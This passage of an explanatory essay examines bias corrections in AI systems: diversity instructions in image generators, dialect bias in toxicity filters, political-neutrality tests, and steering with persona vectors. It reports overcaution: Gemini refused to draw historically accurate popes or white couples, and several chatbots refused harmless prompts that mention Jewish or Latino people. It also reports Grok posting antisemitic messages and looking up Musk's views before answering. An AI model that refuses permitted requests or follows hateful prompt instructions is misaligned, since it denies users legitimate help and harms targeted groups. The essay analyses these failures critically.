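Such a rule works only if it is applied to the right prompts. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, examined the expanded prompts that DALL-E 3 wrote for itself. The expanded prompt for "a group of rich people" described "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some diversity. The expanded prompt for "rich people" didn't mention diversity. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man.

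The same instruction can also affect generators very differently. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested diversity instructions on pictures of five occupations. The people in Imagen 4's pictures became much more varied, DALL-E 3's pictures changed little, and Grok-2 Image often overcorrected until its pictures were uniform again. A developer therefore can't assume that another company's wording will have the same effect on its own model.

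### Gemini in February 2024

Google gave Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people at the beginning of February 2024. On 21 February, social media users began posting Gemini images that showed historical figures as the wrong race. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that requests for German soldiers in the Second World War produced Black men and Asian women in Nazi uniform. When Engadget's staff asked for America's founding fathers and for popes throughout the ages, Gemini drew them as people of colour. The staff then asked it to make the popes historically accurate, and it refused to draw any.

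Gemini also refused some requests for images of white people. It would generate a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple, but not of a white one. As a result, a user who got a historically false picture couldn't always correct it by specifying the race.

Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist". On 22 February, Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, promised to handle history better but defended showing a variety of people for open-ended prompts, such as "a person walking a dog".

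The next day Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

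Raghavan also said that someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, whereas someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. This rule is sensible, but to follow it a system has to recognise which kind of prompt it has received. Raghavan did not say whether Google had rewritten users' prompts, trained the model differently or done both.

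Google wasn't the only company with this problem. Baum and Villasenor note that critics found racially diverse founding fathers in pictures from Meta's Imagine AI. Two competitors making the same mistake suggests a weakness in the method, but doesn't rule out the critics' view that the industry shared a political outlook.

Generators can also get the past wrong without any diversity instruction, so a false picture doesn't prove that somebody corrected the model. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) made 30,000 pictures with three open models, using prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". One model drew too many men cooking in past centuries and too many women in 17th- and 18th-century education. It also drew unexpectedly high shares of non-white people in some agricultural and religious scenes. Some pictures had headphones in the 18th century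 or a laptop in the 1930s. No records cover every activity and period, so the researchers compared the people in the pictures with a language model's estimates, and the demographic results are therefore only a rough guide.

### What a diversity instruction costs in accuracy

Measuring the effect of the instruction itself requires running the same prompt with and without it. Wan, Wu and colleagues built a test from 756 groups of people in real historical events for *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). A language model proposed the events, and the researchers used the model and Wikipedia to record which races or sexes took part. Two people checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the answers correct.

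The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without instructions such as "from diverse racial groups". Software then sorted the faces into seven racial categories. One score is the share of categories for which a picture is correct, meaning it includes a race that was in the real group or leaves out one that wasn't. If everyone in the real group was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, the picture is correct for five of the seven categories and scores 71%.

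These are DALL-E 3's results for race, averaged over two diversity instructions where one was used:

| Prompt | Categories correct | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| Diversity instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| Diversity instruction, with retrieved facts | 69.0% | 1.0 |

The instruction made 55% of the racial test cases more diverse, and in almost two-thirds of those the picture also became less accurate. In the rest, measured accuracy did not fall. Even without any instruction from the researchers, the average picture got more than two of the seven categories wrong. DALL-E 3 may have been adding diversity by itself, but Stable Diffusion scored about the same.

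Wan and colleagues address this by looking up the facts before generating an image. Their system searches Wikipedia for information about the people in the event, uses a language model to summarise who took part, and gives the generator that summary along with the diversity instruction. Asking a language model to reason step by step without looking anything up was less reliable. In some cases the model correctly worked out that only men had taken part, but then planned how to change the gender mix in the image.

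The remedy succeeded partly because the researchers retrieved the facts in the same way they had compiled the test's answers. A mistake in Wikipedia could therefore appear in both and be marked correct. The method also needs a documented event, such as the signing of the Declaration of Independence, so it offers no guidance on what a person walking a dog should look like.

### Knowing when groups differ

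Text models make similar mistakes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan, Ho et al., 2025) gives the example of Gemini suggesting Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of China's last emperor. The paper argues that fairness work has concentrated on making models treat every group alike. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests it reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. It uses the term "difference awareness" for the missing skill of recognising when groups should be treated differently.

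The test has eight parts with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four parts cover facts, such as whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. The other four cover values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. In each part, half the questions require distinguishing between groups and half require treating them the same.

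The researchers calculate two scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 where they don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 60%. Its contextual awareness, the share of its distinctions that were justified, is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. A model that always distinguished between groups could do well on the first score but not on the second.

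Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on two popular fairness tests but rarely scored above 75% on the study's new measures. More capable models were better at avoiding unjustified distinctions, but no better at recognizing real differences.

The researchers then added four standard instructions to be unbiased, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then denied it once told to be fair. Instructions that encouraged distinctions also led the models to make more unjustified ones. A single instruction seems unlikely to teach a model when a difference matters, and Gemini's pictures went wrong for the same reason.

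The factual questions provide better evidence than the value questions. Someone can reject the expected answer to a question about affirmative action without misunderstanding anything, so a low score there may only show disagreement with the researchers. The models are also two years old, and multiple-choice answers don't directly show how a model would draw a picture.

### Three standards for a picture

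People who call a picture biased or overcorrected are comparing it with something, and they often don't say what. One standard is historical fact, meaning who was actually there. Another is present-day proportions, such as the make-up of a profession or a city. The third is a chosen ideal, which might be equal numbers of men and women or a cast that includes every child in a classroom. The standards apply differently to different prompts:

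| Prompt | Historical fact | Present-day proportions | A chosen ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signers of the Declaration of Independence | White men | Not relevant | A deliberately recast version, such as a theatre poster |
| An American software developer | Not relevant | 56% white, by the figures Bianchi and colleagues used | For example, equal shares of each group |
| A person walking a dog | Not relevant | Depends on the country or city | Any mix the developer or user chooses |

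Gemini's images of the founding fathers were historically inaccurate, and Google agreed that they were. A user can ask for a picture that recasts the founders, but nobody had asked for that. Defending the pictures as depictions of an ideal would mean defending Google's decision to choose that ideal for users without telling them.

Software developers are a harder case. Stable Diffusion drew 99% of them as white, which neither matches the American workforce nor gives equal shares to white, Black and Asian people. A generator that drew 56% of them as white would match the workforce but fall short of equal shares. One that drew a third as white would meet the equal-shares standard but look overcorrected to anyone who wanted it to match the workforce. People who agreed on all these figures could still disagree about whether the generator was biased.

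Researchers also choose different standards. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) treated an even split between men and women as unbiased and found significant bias in more than 110 of 120 combinations of model and profession. That test would count a generator as biased for accurately drawing a mostly male profession, while *BAFIS* would have counted it as accurate.

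Even for present-day images, judging whether the proportions are accurate requires choosing a reference population. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew too many Asian people compared with the US census, but Mucher and colleagues point out that its mix was closer to the world's. OpenAI chose the world's population as its reference in 2022. That may suit a prompt for "a person", but it would misrepresent a street in Reykjavik. Proportions also apply only to a set of pictures, so no choice of race can be representative when a user asks for a single lawyer, whereas a historical error is wrong even in one picture.

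People who want image generators to depict an ideal argue that accurate proportions can reinforce past exclusion. Mucher and colleagues imagine a pupil who asks a school's AI for a lawyer six times, sees six white men and concludes that lawyers don't look like her. Only 5% of American lawyers are Black, so accurate pictures would rarely show her a Black lawyer. But an equal mix could also mislead her, by suggesting that the profession is already open to everyone. It might be reasonable to use an equal mix on a careers poster and accurate proportions in a lesson on inequality.

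Jacobi and Sag (2024), in *We are the AI Problem*, see Gemini's pictures as a sign that society wants both diversity and historical accuracy but hasn't settled how to balance them. That explains why no technical fix will satisfy everyone, but it understates Google's responsibility. The two aims rarely conflict in a request for Nazi soldiers, and Google would probably have found the fault by testing a few historical prompts before launch.

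One practical answer is to let users choose a demographic target, such as equal shares or the make-up of a profession. Nizam and Davis (2026) built such a system in *Who Defines Fairness?*. A language model finds the statistics and gives its sources and its confidence in them. If the target for doctors is 55% white, 20% Asian, 6% Black and 19% other, the system divides 100 prompts in those proportions. In tests on four generators, skin tones shifted toward the chosen target. But most users will probably never change such a setting, so a developer would still have to choose the default.

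### Why these pictures rarely lead to discrimination claims

A disparate-treatment claim needs a victim, such as one of the 60 people in group A who lost places under separate thresholds. Nobody loses a job or loan when an image generator depicts a founding father as Black, and every user who types the same prompt uses the same system. Mucher and colleagues argue that the Constitution's limits on racial classification concern sorting real people to distribute benefits or burdens, and that auditors may therefore label generated faces by race.

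Gemini's refusals come closer to discrimination, because a white couple who wanted a picture of a couple like themselves got worse service than a Chinese couple did. The system refused such requests whatever the user's race, which would make disparate treatment hard to prove in an American court. Such a complaint might fit better with the Dutch reasoning in the Breeze case, that an app gives a group less access when it works worse for that group. An employer could also face a claim if generated pictures in its job advertisements signalled a preference for one race, but the claim would concern the advertisement.

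The stronger objections concern accuracy and neutrality. A user who asks for a picture of the founding fathers reasonably expects the people who existed, and a hidden instruction to vary their race works against that request. The FTC's draft policy covers deliberate steering but exempts unintentional errors, and Gemini's pictures involved both. Google deliberately instructed the system to vary the people it drew, but didn't intend it to produce Black Nazi soldiers. The Commission would probably have a better case over the undisclosed instruction than over any particular picture. Gemini's refusals were a neutrality problem, since it drew couples of some ethnicities on request but not others. The executive order on "woke AI" later made accuracy and neutrality conditions for selling language models to the federal government.

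Mucher and colleagues warn that a public body could compel speech by making an AI company meet demographic targets. Pictures are also a traditional form of expression, so a developer that openly prefers showing diverse people by default has a better claim to protection for its editorial choices than a company that sells hiring scores.

Disclosure would address much of the objection about accuracy with little effort. If a generator adds "diverse" to a prompt, it can show the user the full prompt beside the picture and let the user delete the word. This works less well for a preference built in during training, because there is no added word to show.

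## Whether filters and political tuning can make outputs neutral

Developers use filters to keep abuse out of a system, and they tune a chatbot's politics to stop it favouring one side. Both corrections can introduce biases, although some of these are easy to fix. A filter also gives users much less to inspect than a word added to an image prompt does. When a filter blocks a message, the sender sees only a refusal, and everybody else sees nothing.

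### How a filter's mistakes fall on one group

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on messages people have labelled offensive or harmless. It gives each new message a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks anything above a cut-off. The operator can apply the classifier to the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. The classifier will block some harmless messages and miss some harmful ones. If the operator raises the cut-off, it blocks fewer harmless messages but misses more harmful ones.

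Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages from most users, but 10% from a group that sends a tenth of all messages. The average error is 5.5%, so a developer who checked only the average would hardly notice the difference. The filter applies the same cut-off to everyone and has no information about who wrote a message, so the problem resembles disparate impact rather than disparate treatment.

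Such errors often start with the labels in the training data. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that people tended to rate tweets as more toxic when the tweets had features of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Models trained on those ratings reproduced the bias, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if the tweets were in that dialect or came from people who identified themselves as African American. The researchers blamed raters who didn't take dialect into account, and proposed prompting them to consider the writer's dialect or race. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

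A developer can pass this bias on to a language model by detoxifying it, which means adjusting it to produce less offensive text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of doing this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. The adjusted models became less useful on text in African American English and on text that mentioned minority identities. The methods relied on accidental patterns in the toxicity data, so they steered the models away from African American English as well as from insults.

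The reward models used in chatbot training, which score draft answers so that training can favour the better ones, have a similar weakness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) report that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for texts in African American English than for equivalent texts in the mainstream variety.

Safety training may not always make outputs less neutral. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version, using questions in African American English. The uncensored version was about as accurate, but its answers scored 11% higher for ease of reading, which the researchers interpret as a stronger reaction to the dialect. Because the comparison used only questions in that dialect, the uncensored model may write more plainly for everyone.

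### Current filters

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw, with five million queries. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech, so they flagged too much material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including slurs that members of a group had reclaimed and replies that challenged hate speech.

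The filters also missed hateful messages that avoided the obvious words, especially messages about LGBTQIA+ people. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a sentence that links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist but names no race. A filter could therefore block a gay user's post about being gay but let a coded insult through. Changing the cut-off would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

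A newer audit covers the filters that screen prompts for image generators. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, took 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five other varieties of English. These are the results for NSFW-T, an open-source filter, and for OpenAI's moderation service:

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught |
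|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts much more often in Chicano and African American English than in standard English, but less often in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it missed most of the harmful ones, and slightly more of them in dialect. A third filter, LatentGuard, caught more harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English, but it also flagged twice as many harmless ones, so it was probably reacting partly to the dialect.

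Kim and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar text alone could explain the filters' false alarms. They added random typing errors to the standard English prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, on a numerical measure of meaning. The errors changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point. One harmless prompt, about a boy on a skateboard, scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in African American English.

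No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, so some may exaggerate dialect features. The audit also didn't test the complete filtering systems of commercial image generators. Still, the results fit the earlier findings about tweets.

The researchers then trained their own filter and found the fault easy to correct. A filter trained only on standard English was right 95% of the time on average, but only 68% of the time for the group with the lowest accuracy. With equal amounts of all six varieties in the training data, it was almost always right for every group. The gap nearly disappeared even when dialect examples made up only 1% of the data. Real messages would probably be harder to classify, because the training and test prompts came from the same machine translations.

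Balancing the data this way is close to reweighting, because the developer considers dialect, which often indicates race, when choosing examples. But the balanced filter worked better for dialect speakers and no worse for anyone else, so opponents of group-aware corrections would struggle to identify anyone it harmed.

### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

Training also teaches chatbots to refuse some requests without a separate filter. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmless and harmful prompts. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the ground that its reply might seem discriminatory.

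Disabled people were less protected from real abuse. Airavata, an Indian model, produced harmful text in response to 9% of the hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the audit.

Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones, although developers sometimes defend wrongful refusals as necessary for safety. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one test and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.2%. The refusal figures are more reliable than the compliance figures, because the two language models used to judge whether answers were harmful often gave different ratings.

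Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models protect every group from the same insult. They put 41 groups into 800 hostile requests, such as a request for an essay on why members of the group shouldn't hold important jobs, and sent them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among religious groups, the models most often refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always among the three most protected, and Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least. In one example, a model declined to list stereotypes about Mexicans and then listed some about the French.

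A developer could defend this pattern by arguing that insults do more damage to groups that already face hatred. That policy is reasonable but not neutral, and users can't judge it unless the developer states it. A French user who sees only the two answers has much the same complaint as users who asked Gemini for pictures of white couples and were refused.

Other differences don't seem to follow any policy. In *VISTA* (2026), two of six image-reading models often refused to answer questions about people in pictures. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people, 36.6% of white people and 35.4% of Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision also refused most often for Asian people, at 64.7%, and least often for Middle Eastern people, at 49.1%. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

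Safety training can also hide a bias from the people testing for it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models spoke well of African Americans when the prompt stated a person's race, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested it. The difference was larger in models trained on human feedback. An audit whose prompts only named racial groups would have missed the bias against dialect.

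### What counts as politically neutral

Almost everyone agrees that the skateboard prompt is harmless, so blocking it is a mistake. Political answers are harder to judge because people disagree about what a neutral one looks like. President Trump's demand for unbiased models initially came without a way to define or measure bias, as the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall complained in his essay *AI's Political Architecture*. OpenAI, Anthropic and a team that includes Hall have each built a test, but the tests score answers by different criteria.

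#### OpenAI's test

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. On immigration, for example, one prompt is a question about the border's role in security and the economy, and another is a complaint that the country is being invaded. A neutral model should give equally balanced answers however slanted the question is.

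GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side of a question that has several
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones.

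OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The share among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI set the standard, wrote the reference answers, and supplied both the grader and the models being tested.

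#### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) treats neutrality as equal help for both sides. For instance, a tester asks a model to argue for the Democrats' health policy and then for the Republicans'. A grader compares the depth, engagement and evidence in the two answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

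Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The last column shows whether the model ran with the system prompt that its developer normally uses:

| Model | Even-handedness | Developer's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt included an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably change the results. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher with a similar instruction, though Gemini came first without one. Anthropic also trains Claude toward written character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

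Like OpenAI, Anthropic used its own model as the grader, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked every answer, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample for comparison, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. That makes it unlikely that Claude simply favoured its own answers, but both models could still miss the same bias. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Llama 4's answers, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that hadn't done what the user asked.

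The test measures symmetry, so a model could pass by writing equally weak essays for both parties. It could also argue well for either side on request and still lean one way when a user asks an open question.

#### Asking readers

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put open questions on 30 political topics to 24 models. They then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers, which produced 180,126 judgements. They treated an answer as neutral if readers saw no slant in it. Nearly all the models seemed left-leaning, even to many Democrats, and one widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

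*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average indistinguishable from neutral. xAI's models had the second strongest left-leaning slant, although the company advertises unbiased answers.

The researchers also tried to correct the models by instructing them to be neutral. The answers then expressed more ambivalence, readers trusted them more, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. A neutral answer on the death penalty, for example, gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that American states remain divided.

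An advantage of this method is that developers don't judge their own models, but readers can be wrong. An accurate answer may seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts, and a tuned model might learn to sound doubtful about well-established facts. Westwood and colleagues mostly chose questions about conflicting values, where this matters less. Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh how slanted an answer seems.

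The same company can rank very differently on different tests. Readers saw xAI's models as strongly left-leaning in spring 2025, and Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test that November. Grok 4 was newer, but the results may be compatible anyway, since the prompts in the first test called for a model's answer and those in the second mostly called for it to argue a case.

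Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models gave much more culturally progressive answers than open ones. When classifying news articles, the models often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Grading a chatbot's answer is a different task from classifying news, but these errors are a reason for caution about any test in which one language model judges another's politics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, which newer releases have replaced.

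### Grok in July 2025

xAI's attempts to remove a left-leaning slant from Grok show how such tuning can go wrong. In June 2025 Grok said on X that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. Elon Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

xAI made the change through the system prompt. By early July the prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, Fortune (2025) reports. It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

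On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting from users. That day xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, and in the evening it paused Grok's replies. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

When xAI apologised on 11 July, it blamed other instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its statement. An update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI tested them and found three lines responsible:

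- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines together led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hatred already in a thread.

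Only xAI could run those tests, so its explanation is hard to check. The old line about offending people also closely resembles the one xAI had added a few days earlier, so the new prompt may have contributed. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the political instruction was only part of the problem. Matching a user's tone is harmless in most conversations, but it became dangerous in a chatbot that was also allowed to offend and was replying to extremists.

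The tuning did not make Grok neutral either. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under successive system prompts. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly those on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. The Decoder says only that these answers still leaned left. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

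Some of the changes affected factual claims. When asked in May whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer. With the July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The Times could trace this change because it had the earlier prompts, which is a practical reason to publish them.

A chatbot can also acquire a slant that nobody wrote into its prompt. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. xAI said this happened because the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). xAI then changed the prompts again.

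### Persona vectors

Instructions like Grok's are imprecise because the developer has to guess how the model will interpret them. Anthropic has tested a more direct method, which changes the model's activations. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the developer starts with a trait, such as flattery, and a description of it. An automated system writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite, then records the activations in each case. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

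persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of the vector while the model is producing an answer:

new activations = old activations + strength × persona vector

Steering with a positive strength increases the trait, and a negative strength suppresses it. When the researchers added the vector for flattery, the model began to flatter the user, which is good evidence that the vector affects the trait and isn't just correlated with it. Unlike the hiring edit by Karvonen and Marks, persona steering pushes every answer by the same amount.

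The researchers deliberately trained two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data that made them malicious, flattering or prone to inventing facts. Steering the models afterwards by subtracting the vectors for these traits suppressed the traits, but it also made the models less capable in general.

Adding the unwanted vector during training worked better. When the researchers supply the bad trait this way, the model doesn't need to learn it to fit the data. They remove the vector when training ends, and the model behaves well. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test hardly fell with this method.

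Persona vectors can also serve as a warning. In Anthropic's tests, the vector for a trait became active before the model wrote its answer, so an operator could notice a shift before the model produced an offensive post. Anthropic's later *Assistant Axis* found one direction closely associated with a helpful, professional manner, which can show when a model drifts away from it. A monitor like this might have caught Grok's change of character sooner, but nobody appears to have tested that.

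Developers can also combine vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes researchers who computed ten vectors, one for each end of five standard dimensions of human personality, and mixed them to control several traits at once.

None of the traits in Anthropic's experiments was political. A developer could try to compute a vector for political bias, but would first have to describe a biased answer and an unbiased one. The vector would reproduce whatever definition the developer chose. A vector based on OpenAI's definition would probably differ from one based on readers' judgements.

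### Whether neutrality is possible at all

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that complete neutrality is impossible under any definition. A moderate answer is also a political position. Refusing to take a side tends to help the stronger side, and even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because a developer's intentions are hidden and an answer's political effects are uncertain. Their technical argument is that models learn from biased data and biased raters.

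The philosophical argument succeeds against anyone who promises a perfectly neutral chatbot. The technical argument is weaker, since biased data makes neutrality difficult without making it impossible. Neither implies that every chatbot is equally biased. One that writes a good essay for either party is plainly more neutral than one that writes for only one. Fisher and colleagues agree, and treat neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it, which would work as follows if a user asked whether to abolish the death penalty:

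| Approach | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Can frustrate users or withhold information they need |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as which states use it | The choice of facts can suggest a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The main arguments on each side | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | An opinion with a label describing its slant | The opinion can still influence the user |
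| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user | Ignores what this user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that fits the user's own politics | Can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | A published account of the chatbot's leanings | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different politics | Users may be confused or overloaded |

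Some of these approaches conflict. Under reflective neutrality, a chatbot would adopt a conservative user's outlook, which OpenAI's test could penalise as amplifying the user's slant. Anthropic's paired prompts come closest to uniform neutrality, and the instruction that Westwood and colleagues tested produces something like reasonable pluralism. A company can choose among these approaches, but a government that imposed one would face the same First Amendment objections that Florida's and Texas's content moderation laws faced.

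Fisher and colleagues also found that GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 in about 8%. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with it only 75% of the time on small samples. Even if the 99.3% figure is right, answers that present several views may still seem slanted, since OpenAI's models seemed the most left-leaning to readers in the study by Westwood and colleagues.

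Deciding which questions need a balanced answer is a political choice. Fisher and colleagues thought a model should simply affirm the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several views in 68.8% of its answers about those rights and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Someone who regards the rights as settled would call that a failure, while someone who thinks governments may reasonably disagree about them could call it fair. Measuring the model can't show a company which questions to treat as settled, though the company can publish its list.

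Fisher and colleagues suggest giving each model a "Political Nutrition Label" that describes its leanings on separate subjects, such as economic and social policy, and where those leanings may come from. A label would help users choose a chatbot and would address much of the complaint about hidden steering. It would do less to protect them from bias in the chatbot they chose. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models still influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about the bias.
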